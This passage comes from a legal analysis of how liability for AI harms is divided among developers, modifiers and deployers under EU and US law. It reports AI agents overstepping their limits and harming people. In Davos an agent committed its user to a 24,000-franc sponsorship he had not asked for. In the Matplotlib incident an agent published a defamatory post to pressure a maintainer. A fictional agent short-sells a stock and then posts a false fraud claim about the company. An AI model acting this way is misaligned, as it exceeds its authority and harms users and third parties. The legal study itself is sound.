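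European law leaves a smaller gap for regulators. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order that is likely to give a false or misleading signal can be manipulation even if nobody intended it, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Spreading false information can be manipulation if the person who spread it "ought to have known" that it was false or misleading. Separate rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls to ensure that their systems cannot be used for market abuse. A European regulator could therefore act against Mizuta's program on the basis of its orders, and against the $40 million summary by showing that a competent company would have checked it. However, the EU does not require member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime unless it was intentional, so a prosecutor there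 could lack the same evidence as one in Chicago.

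## How responsibility is divided between developer, modifier and deployer

Two Sigma built and ran its own models, so the SEC had only one firm to deal with. Many companies instead license a model from a developer, adapt it or pay a vendor to adapt it, and use the result under their own name. When such a system causes harm, each firm can point to choices another firm made.

### Becoming a provider under the EU AI Act

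The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider and fewer on the deployer. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The difference matters most for high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and check that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. These duties start to apply in late 2027 or 2028, and most automated news sites will fall outside them.

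Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other outsider becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

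The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the original provider must still give the new provider adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This helps because developers know about weaknesses in their models that their customers often don't.

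A developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so many developers will want such a clause. Draft Commission guidelines would limit its value. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if the developer's marketing or examples promote high-risk uses, its system would count as intended for those uses even if the terms of service exclude them.

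### Which changes are substantial

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

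Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The retailer can make that last change on the vendor's own settings screen without new code or data, but the change can still affect who gets an interview.

If the vendor's assessment covered a range of weights beforehand, a customer who stays within that range has probably not made a substantial modification. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start but covers more of its customers' later changes, while a narrow one leaves customers to carry out new assessments. A customer who has never seen the assessment can't tell when it is about to become a provider.

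A system's purpose can change without any technical change. A company that prompts a general chatbot to turn CVs into a ranked shortlist has built a recruiting tool and becomes its provider. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if HR employees rank the applicants themselves but ask its general assistant to summarize each CV. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

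It can also be unclear which firm is responsible when none of them makes a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that scores patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's alarm system uses those scores to set how closely patients are monitored afterwards. A planned update makes the first vendor's software more accurate but slightly changes what a given score means. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Both vendors may have complied with the Act. In a negligence case, a patient would probably ask why the hospital, which connected the two systems, did not test them together after the update.

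### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who must comply once someone else has fine-tuned the model.

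Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

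For a model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A fine-tune of 10²¹ operations uses about 0.03% as much compute as the original training and would have to be 1,000 times larger to reach the threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, Freshfields reports, the line is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. These substitutes can be much stricter than the main rule:

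| Original training compute | Line if the modifier knows it | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10²⁴, no systemic risk | 10²⁴ | about 3.3×10²² |
| 10²⁶, systemic risk | about 3.3×10²⁵ | about 3.3×10²⁴ |

A modifier that uses 5×10²² operations on the first model has added less than 2% to the original training compute. This is far below the threshold that applies if the modifier knows the original figure, but above the one that applies if it doesn't.

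A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and each case still needs individual assessment.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 bad answers in a single field. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8×10¹⁸ operations. If the developer had used 3×10²⁴ operations to train the original model, the modification would use less than 1/500,000 of a threshold set at one third of the original compute.

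The Commission chose this rule so that people could build on existing models without documenting them from scratch. Compute is also easy to calculate in advance, whereas the results of a behaviour test can depend on who scores the answers. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding who has to file paperwork, but it would be a bad one for deciding who pays for an injury. According to the FAQ, the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a firm can't defend a negligence claim by showing that its fine-tune was small. The one-third threshold also doesn't apply to high-risk systems, where even a new system prompt or filter could be a substantial modification.

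### Modifiers under the product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive also uses substantial modification, but uses it to decide who compensates an injured person. Under Article 8, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer.

The directive uses product safety law's definition of a substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Training compute is not part of this test, so a firm could be liable as a manufacturer after a very small training run, for example if it fine-tunes a general chatbot to give car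 repair advice and the chatbot tells a customer to work under a car without supports.

Two defences divide responsibility by the origin of the defect. The modifier is not liable if the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. The original manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This division works well for a tractor with a new engine, but it is harder to identify the unaffected parts of a language model, because fine-tuning can change its behaviour on subjects that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. The original manufacturer may also have trouble using its defence while it can still update the product.

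It is also unclear when a modification is "outside the original manufacturer's control". Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Many customers fine-tune models through a paid service on the developer's servers, and an injured person could argue that the developer has consented to whatever its customers do there. The developer would answer that it agreed to fine-tuning in general and never saw the dangerous training examples. The directive does not settle how specific the consent must be. Even if the developer wins that argument, it may still be liable as the maker of a defective component.

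### Who answered for outputs in the Munich copyright cases

Users also influence what a system produces, so a company may try to shift responsibility to them. OpenAI and the music generator Suno both tried this in court cases against GEMA, the German society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. Munich Regional Court I decided both cases at first instance.

The first case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, concerned the lyrics of nine German songs and was decided on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, 2025). GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked ChatGPT questions such as what the words of a named song were, and it had reproduced recognizable parts of the lyrics. For some tests, they had set up custom versions of the chatbot with instructions describing it as an expert who could reproduce lyrics completely and correctly.

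The court held OpenAI responsible for copying the lyrics and for making them available to the public, since it gave people access to them through its models and chatbot. To decide who made a copy, German courts borrow a test from criminal law and ask who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, while the users' prompts were simple and did not specify the content. The court reasoned that typing a prompt merely triggers the copy. It distinguished this from online radio recorders, where the customer counts as the person who makes the recording.

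The court said control could pass to a user who provokes an output, but it did not define provocation. The second judgment, LG München I (2026) in GEMA's case against Suno, gives a better idea of the boundary. For each of six songs, people working for GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "Disco, late 70s". They repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times and chose the recording that showed the infringement most clearly.

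Suno's argument was stronger than OpenAI's. Someone who enters the title and full lyrics of "Forever Young" plainly wants that song, and someone who tries 176 times can keep going until an unusual result appears. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. If each had an independent 1% chance of resembling the original, the chance of at least one match would be about 97%.

The court nevertheless held Suno responsible on 31 July 2026. GEMA had supplied no melody, harmony or rhythm, and repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same. Repeatedly changing the prompt to push the output in a certain direction would be different. The court also noted that people had posted videos explaining how to make cover versions with Suno in this way, so the company could expect users to do so.

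This is convincing because the court looked at who supplied the protected material, regardless of what the user hoped to get. By similar reasoning, a user who asks a chatbot whether a company is a scam has not supplied the false accusation in the answer, but a user who dictates the accusation and asks for a press release has. Repeated attempts are better evidence of what a system can produce than of how often it does so. Evidence of what it can produce is enough for an order to stop, but frequency matters more when a court calculates damages.

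Neither case divides responsibility between a developer and a separate deployer, because OpenAI and Suno each filled both roles. If the roles were split, the court's reasons would suggest that the developer is responsible for choosing the training data and architecture, and that the company that puts the chatbot on its website is responsible for giving the public access. A deployer could therefore be responsible for making lyrics available even if it didn't know that the model had memorized them.

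Both rulings could still change. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI judgment is under appeal, and CMS notes that the Suno judgment is not yet final.

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law has let one plaintiff sue a vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. After all of them rejected him, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

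The federal laws the plaintiff relied on cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court for Northern California allowed him to argue that Workday was its customers' agent. He alleged that employers had handed Workday part of the traditional work of hiring, because its software rejected some applicants and recommended others. The possible agent under the ruling is the company, although the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes it as Workday's tools. Agency normally makes the principal liable for what its agent does. These laws make the agent liable too, without relieving the employer.

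Lin distinguished software that only applies an employer's own criteria, so it matters how the employer and the vendor divide the configuring work. If an employer sets the software to reject drivers without a licence, the vendor has a good argument that it made no hiring decision. That argument is much weaker if the vendor's model learned its own criteria for a promising applicant. Lin was also concerned that the law would have a gap without the agency theory. If a vendor secretly built its software to exclude a certain group, its customers would not have intended to discriminate, and perhaps nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

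In May 2025, Lin let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, subject to later review. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. In June 2026, Frankfurt Kurnit still said that the claims may proceed.

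### Indemnities and contribution

Firms can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim, for example through an *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Frankfurt Kurnit expects deployers to ask vendors for indemnities against unauthorized actions by the software, privacy violations and malfunctions, while vendors try to cap their liability and pass duties to the deployer.

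Contracts between developers, modifiers and deployers don't bind the people a system harms. A deployer that owes a customer damages still owes them even if its contract says the vendor will pay. The EU's product liability directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Contracts generally don't bind regulators either. The AI Act makes an exception when a company puts its own name on another company's high-risk system, and lets the two agree to divide the provider's duties differently.

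Without an indemnity, a company that has paid more than its share may have a claim for *contribution* against others who are also liable. Suppose a jury in a California negligence case awards $100,000 for medical bills and lost pay and $200,000 for pain and suffering, and assigns 40% of the fault to the deployer and 60% to the developer. Under California law, the injured person can collect the full $100,000 from either company, but each company owes only its own share of the $200,000. The deployer may therefore have to pay $100,000 plus $80,000, a total of $180,000. Its 40% share of the whole award is $120,000, so it can claim $60,000 back from the developer.

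If the developer is bankrupt, the deployer loses that $60,000, and the injured person loses the developer's $120,000 share for pain and suffering. If the developer is solvent but the contract caps all claims between the two firms at one year's fees, or $20,000, the deployer recovers only that amount, while the injured person can still collect in full.

Under the EU directive, an injured person can claim the whole amount from any company liable for the same damage, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm. This agreement protects the small firm from a reimbursement claim that could ruin it, but leaves the manufacturer to pay for the firm's mistakes.

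Vendors will try to make human review a condition of the contract, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. A deployer that skips the review could then lose its indemnity, and an injured person's lawyer could use the same clause as evidence that the deployer knew somebody should have been checking.

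## Answering for what an AI agent does

A contract between a vendor and a deployer can require a person to check an AI agent's actions, but many people use agents so that they don't have to check. The agent may order goods, accept terms or publish an accusation before its user knows. The law has long had rules for people who act through others, but under American law those rules don't cover software, even when it is called an "agent".

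### Legal agents

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the American rules. Suppose a café owner hires a manager and tells her to buy coffee for up to $1,000 a month.

The manager has *actual authority* to make any purchase she reasonably believes the owner wants, based on what the owner has told her. If she orders $800 of coffee with that authority, the owner has to pay for it.

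*Apparent authority* depends on what the principal's conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe. If the owner introduced the manager to a supplier as the person in charge of buying and never mentioned the limit, the owner may also have to pay for a $3,000 order. The manager can't create this authority just by claiming to have it.

If she buys an espresso machine without either kind of authority, the owner can accept the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. Keeping and using the machine can count as acceptance, but generally only if the owner already knows the important facts.

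Those rules mostly concern contracts. For injuries, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, however carefully the employer chose and trained them. If the manager carelessly hits a cyclist while collecting coffee, the owner is liable. The owner usually remains liable if the manager makes a short stop on the way (a "detour"), but not if the manager departs substantially from the errand for personal purposes (a "frolic"). An independent contractor decides how to do the work, and whoever hires one is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness.

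### Software as an instrument

According to the Restatement, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even if they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The *Mobley* ruling is consistent with this, because the possible agent there was Workday, a company.

If courts treated AI agents as legal agents, deployers would be worse off in some cases and better off in others. Suppose a landlord's AI agent tells a tenant that it is safe to relight a leaking boiler. If an employee had carelessly given that advice, the landlord would be liable even if the landlord had done nothing wrong. Because the advice came from software, the tenant has to show that the landlord was careless in setting it up or supervising it, or find another basis for the claim, such as a defective product. The landlord may therefore reduce its liability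 by replacing staff with software. Since software has no duty to breach, a court that wanted to prevent this would have to ask whether a person who gave the same advice would have been careless.

In contract disputes, treating software as a legal agent could help the company that deploys it. If the software is only a tool, its messages are the company's own, so the company can't argue that the tool lacked authority. A court asks what the recipient reasonably understood. If the software were a legal agent, the company could argue that the software had exceeded its authority and that the recipient should have realized this. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the recipient herself, but software has no money to do so.

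What a human agent learns on the job usually counts as her principal's knowledge. If this rule applied to software, a company would have notice of any complaint its AI agent had processed, even if no employee had seen it. That would matter a great deal in defamation cases that depend on notice. But the rule would also discourage companies from running checks, as with Meta's automated review of advertisements.

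Mukherjee and Chang point to an old way of limiting liability for the acts of someone who can't be sued. Roman law denied slaves legal personhood but let them trade with a fund their master had assigned to them. The master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, and otherwise only up to the value of the fund. A modern version might limit a user's liability to the agent's budget. That would be reasonable for purchases if sellers could see the budget, but it makes no sense for injuries, because the victim never agreed to deal with the agent.

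### Contracts that no person has read

American contract law dealt with automated deals before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and 49 states have adopted it (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*), while New York has its own statute. Under section 14 of the act, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. A program can also form a contract with a person. The act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but the official comments describe it as a tool of whoever uses it.

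Section 14 rules out the argument that no contract exists because nobody agreed to it. Ordinary contract law still decides what the terms are and whether a mistake undoes the deal, so not every automated message is binding. Under Section 10, someone who types 11 instead of 1 while ordering from a seller's software can sometimes cancel if the software gave no chance to correct the error. This rule does not cover a buyer whose own AI agent orders 11 by mistake.

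The leading case on mistakes by software is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided on 24 February 2020. B2C2 traded automatically on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The B2C2 director who wrote its trading program had included fallback prices, such as 10 bitcoin for one ether, for times when the program lacked market data. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's own price data. Quoine's software then closed the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money by buying about 309 ether from B2C2 for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

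Quoine argued that its customers would never knowingly have agreed to such a price. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, but no person on either side had known about these trades when they happened. The programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so they did only what their programmers had told them to do. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether the director who had written the program had known, between writing it and the trades, that anyone who accepted his price would be making a mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit it. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

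The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. He considered the error obvious.

The majority's test works poorly for a system that composes its own plan. The developer trained the model without any particular trade in mind, and the deployer may have written only "buy laptops as cheaply as possible". Suppose a seller lists $1,500 laptops at $15 by mistake. The agent orders 100, after writing in its log that the price is probably an error and that it should buy before the seller notices. Nobody at the buyer knew of the mistake, so under the majority's test the buyer could keep a windfall of $148,500. If an employee had written the same note, the buyer would probably lose.

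A court could treat the note as if an employee had written it. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision, and a buyer could switch off the log. Mance's question suits such systems better because it requires only the price and the circumstances. The majority's test is still useful in one situation, when a deployer has seen its agent exploit earlier pricing errors and leaves it running. The test counts what people learn up to the moment of the contract, so that deployer can't claim ignorance of the next error.

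### Davos and Matplotlib

Two incidents from early 2026 raise these problems with real agents. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts the first from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a 24,000 Swiss franc (roughly $31,000) corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

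If the agent was only a tool, Heyneman had a contract as long as the businessman reasonably took the messages as Heyneman's acceptance. If it was a legal agent, Heyneman could reply that he had asked for meetings and had never suggested to anyone that it could spend $31,000. Swiss law might have governed the deal, but the same two questions would matter.

The second incident hurt someone who had not used the agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. As Willison (2026) describes, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a minor performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed the submission. The agent behind the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog The Shamblog, calls the post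 an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The Shamblog adds that Ars Technica's coverage of the incident then included AI-fabricated quotes.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent used OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*, and ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers. Yao reports that the agent had broad freedom to find bugs, submit code, respond to activity on GitHub and write a blog, with minimal prompting. The operator later shared an instruction file that included directions to have strong opinions and not to stand down.

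Nobody checked the blog before publication. The Decoder reports that the operator has apologized to Shambaugh and says they neither commissioned the post nor read it beforehand. In a later post, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and that no single company could see everything the agent was doing because the operator rotated the models.

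Most of what is known about the setup therefore comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has an interest in denying having ordered the attack. Even by that account, some of the operator's choices are open to criticism. The isolated machine protected the operator's personal data, but the agent could still hurt other people through accounts that reached the public internet. The agent's instructions, like Grok's in July 2025, would look fairly harmless in another setting, but they make public quarrels predictable when given to an agent that submits unrequested code to strangers and has a blog.

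If Shambaugh sued for defamation in the United States, he would have a good argument that the operator was careless to let the agent publish unread posts about real people. He would have more trouble showing that the post was false in the legal sense, because an accusation of prejudice is often an opinion. If the operator read the post during the six days and left it online, this would resemble ratification, and it would be hard to blame the software for what happened afterwards.

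### Treating the deployer like an employer

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (*Guardian*, 24 June 2026) that AI agents "are agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and that the law should treat them as such. A company would answer for an AI writer, lawyer or doctor as it would for a human one. Otherwise, they argue, companies would have a reason to replace people with software that is cheaper and also frees them from responsibility for its mistakes. They accept that their proposal would make some uses of AI agents unprofitable.

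The article's point about incentives is strong, and the example of the landlord's boiler shows the problem is real. But the article overstates what employers owe when it says that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in its writers' summaries. A newspaper doesn't have to pay for every error its reporters make, only for those that amount to a legal wrong such as defamation. Treating AI like human staff would therefore give people harmed by AI less than the article suggests.

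flyingpenguin's blog post *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* raises a more serious problem, which is that the customer may be the one who deploys the agent. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility when an agent buys something the customer doesn't want. But a shopping agent acts for the customer, who would be the principal under the rule they propose, whereas Air Canada's chatbot in *Moffatt* spoke for the airline to a customer. The post would hold Visa responsible for malfunctions and the customer responsible for purchases they authorized and merely regret. It adds that customers can abuse a rule too, by blaming the agent for every purchase they regret.

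That division is sensible, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. If a customer asks for the cheapest flight to Rome next week and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket that leaves at four in the morning, it is hard to say whether the agent malfunctioned. American credit card law doesn't help much. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but defines unauthorized use as use by "a person other than the cardholder" who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority. An AI agent is not a person, so a bank could argue that the cardholder made the purchase.

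### Care without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or believed, but software has no intentions. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people who design and deploy the software. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

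Ayres and Balkin's approach differs from Schneier and Sanders's when a deployer has been careful. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did everything right. Under a standard of reasonable care, a landlord that had tested its agent thoroughly on questions about gas leaks might owe nothing for one bad answer. Ayres and Balkin's approach would therefore preserve part of the incentive to replace staff with agents, unless courts chose strict liability, which is also an objective standard.

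Mukherjee and Chang, in contrast, look for evidence of fault inside the system. They would have courts examine the goals it pursued in place of intent, its predictions in place of foresight and its safety features in place of care, and then trace these back to the people responsible. Safety features are good evidence of what people chose, but goals are much weaker evidence because fine-tuning can produce hostile behaviour that nobody wanted. Their *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues that sometimes nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, and that the law should then hold the enterprise liable or compensate victims regardless of fault.

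Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* draws on economics and agency law to explain why AI agents are difficult to supervise. Principals normally control human agents by paying them, watching them and punishing misconduct. Software doesn't respond to pay or punishment, and it can act too quickly and opaquely for people to watch. If an agent takes 5,000 actions a day, a supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each needs almost 42 hours to review one day's actions. Kolt therefore wants technical and legal systems that make agents' actions visible and support liability for them. His analysis suggests that a deployer's promise to supervise an agent means little unless the deployer specifies what someone will check. He doesn't offer a formula for dividing a particular loss.

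### Reading the log

Yao offers a method for dividing losses. A court would examine the interaction log, a timestamped record of prompts, tool calls and approvals, and classify the step that caused the harm rather than the whole incident. It would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a recorded chain of smaller goals or tool calls connected that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was risky enough to need confirmation.

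If an intact chain connects the agent's step to the user's goal, the agent chose an unauthorized means to that goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so the user is generally not liable for a method they did not control or approve. In his example of the sponsorship, Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means, so the developer or deployer may be liable if the system let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If no chain connects the step to the goal, the agent was on a "computational frolic", and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. When a person acts on a system's advice, such as a lawyer who files invented citations, responsibility depends on whether the system showed its sources and uncertainty.

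The agent would have to describe its plan and get approval before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. A user who knowingly switches to autonomous mode bears more of the fault, but that choice would not excuse a design that lets the agent invent accusations about strangers. Whoever controls the logging must preserve the records, and a court could hold gaps against them, much as the judge in Forrest's case did with Meta's missing advertising data.

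Someone injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but someone injured by an AI agent can't sue the agent. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, which may be good policy but does not follow from the old rule. The contractor comparison also favors inattentive users, because a user who controls less of the work looks more like a contractor's client. Yao limits this by reducing protection for users who knowingly grant an agent broad powers.

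The frolic comparison is even weaker, because an employee on a frolic is pursuing private purposes, which software doesn't have. A user who denies liability because the agent strayed from its task on its own is also making an argument very close to the one AB 316 bars in California.

Yao acknowledges that people may get used to clicking through confirmations, that the company keeping the log is often the one facing the lawsuit, and that nobody has yet tested the method against court decisions. The Shambaugh case adds a practical difficulty. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's own machine, so the operator would hold the most important records, and there may be no company behind the agent that could pay.

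| Approach | Davos sponsorship | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Software as an instrument | Binds the user if the messages reasonably looked like his acceptance | Operator liable if careless |
| Deployer answers as for a human agent | Binds the user if the agent had actual or apparent authority, assuming that he is the deployer | Operator liable if a human assistant who wrote the post would be, however careful the operator was |
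| Ayres and Balkin | Depends on what the messages reasonably conveyed | Operator or developer liable without reasonable safeguards |
| Yao | Developer or deployer may bear the loss if there was no confirmation step | Shared according to the freedom the operator granted and the missing review step |

The rows also differ in whom they protect. The first three mainly concern whether the businessman can hold Heyneman to the deal, while Yao's method concerns whether Heyneman can recover his loss from the company that supplied the agent. A court could combine one of the first three with Yao's method, enforcing the sponsorship and then letting Heyneman pass some of the cost on to the supplier.

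### The draft SAFE AI Act

A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would place more of the responsibility on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. The outline includes required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for the developers of the most advanced models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in the newsletter Transformer (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

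Such a clause would help Shambaugh, who was a third party, more than Heyneman, who was the user and lost his own money. But Shambaugh would first have to find out which of the operator's several models wrote the post, and whether that model's developer was large enough to fall under the act.

Liability would also depend on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended whenever the developer didn't want it, developers would be liable for almost everything users do with their models, including deliberate fraud. If the user must also not have wanted it, a developer could defend itself by pointing to the user's instructions. The two sides could then dispute whether a user who told an agent not to stand down wanted what it did next.

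The draft is not law, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that a separate proposal by Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If developers had to pay for harm that agents cause to third parties, they would probably restrict what deployers can configure, for example by refusing to let an agent publish under its own account without approval. An operator who wanted more freedom could switch to an open-weight model, whose developer can't enforce such a restriction once someone else runs it.

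## A worked example: an agent that publishes company alerts

Larkfield is a fictional firm in California that sells alerts about listed companies. Its agent runs on a language model that Larkfield licensed from a developer and fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own old alerts. Larkfield gives the agent company filings and posts from an investors' forum, and instructs it to write "decisive" alerts. Software ranks the drafts by expected clicks, and the agent posts the top ones in English and German on a public website without anyone reading them first. The agent is also allowed to trade up to €5,000 at a time for Larkfield's own account.

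One Monday the agent posts: "Denholt is under investigation for accounting fraud. Get out now." Denholt, also invented, is a pump maker whose shares trade in Frankfurt and New York. Neither of the alert's two sources supports the claim. One is a filing that mentioned that regulators had questioned one of Denholt's customers, and the other is a forum post asking whether anyone was looking into Denholt's accounts.

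Twenty minutes before the alert, the agent sold 400 borrowed Denholt shares at €12. Afterwards, it buys them back at €10.80 for a profit of €480. A subscriber sells 1,000 shares at the lower price, and a customer cancels an order for pumps. Denholt complains on Tuesday through Larkfield's contact form. The next Monday, the agent posts that regulators are "examining Denholt's books".

The falsehood is realistic. Wolf River Electric's *Wolf River Google AI Lawsuit* (2025) quotes a Google text that described the solar contractor as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General". This example assumes that courts in both the United States and Germany would hear Denholt's claims.

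### The seven choices

Larkfield's software wrote the false sentence, and Larkfield publishes the alerts on its own site, so most of its choices matter more to whether it was at fault than to whether the sentence is attributable to it. In the United States, Section 230 would probably not protect Larkfield, because no one else supplied the claim. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, Hoover Institution, 2026) takes this view of AI-generated content generally.

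Under the reasoning of LG München I (2026) about AI Overviews, the alert would be Larkfield's own statement in Germany. The court also relied on Google's sole influence over its algorithms. That reason applies less well to a firm that licenses its model, but Larkfield still chose the sources and wrote the instructions. Google is appealing, so the German answer is less certain than the American one. Google describes the case as about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026).

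*Sources.* Reading an anonymous forum is lawful and hardly affects attribution, but publishing accusations of fraud from it without checking them is good evidence of carelessness. An anonymous post also would not be enough to prove the accusation, which Larkfield would have to do in Germany. In the United States, Denholt would have to show that the alert was false. Because authorities often begin investigations in secret, both sides may be unable to prove much, and the burden of proof could decide the case.

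Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 old alerts almost certainly doesn't make Larkfield the provider of a general-purpose model, because it falls far below the EU's one-third threshold. The fine-tuning is relevant to whether Larkfield was at fault if the alerts taught the model to drop qualifications and a simple test would have shown this.

Denholt has no product liability claim, because it is a company and what it lost was sales and reputation. The AI Act also gives it no claim for an injunction or damages. As LG München I noted, the Act only lets an injured company complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to its existing remedies.

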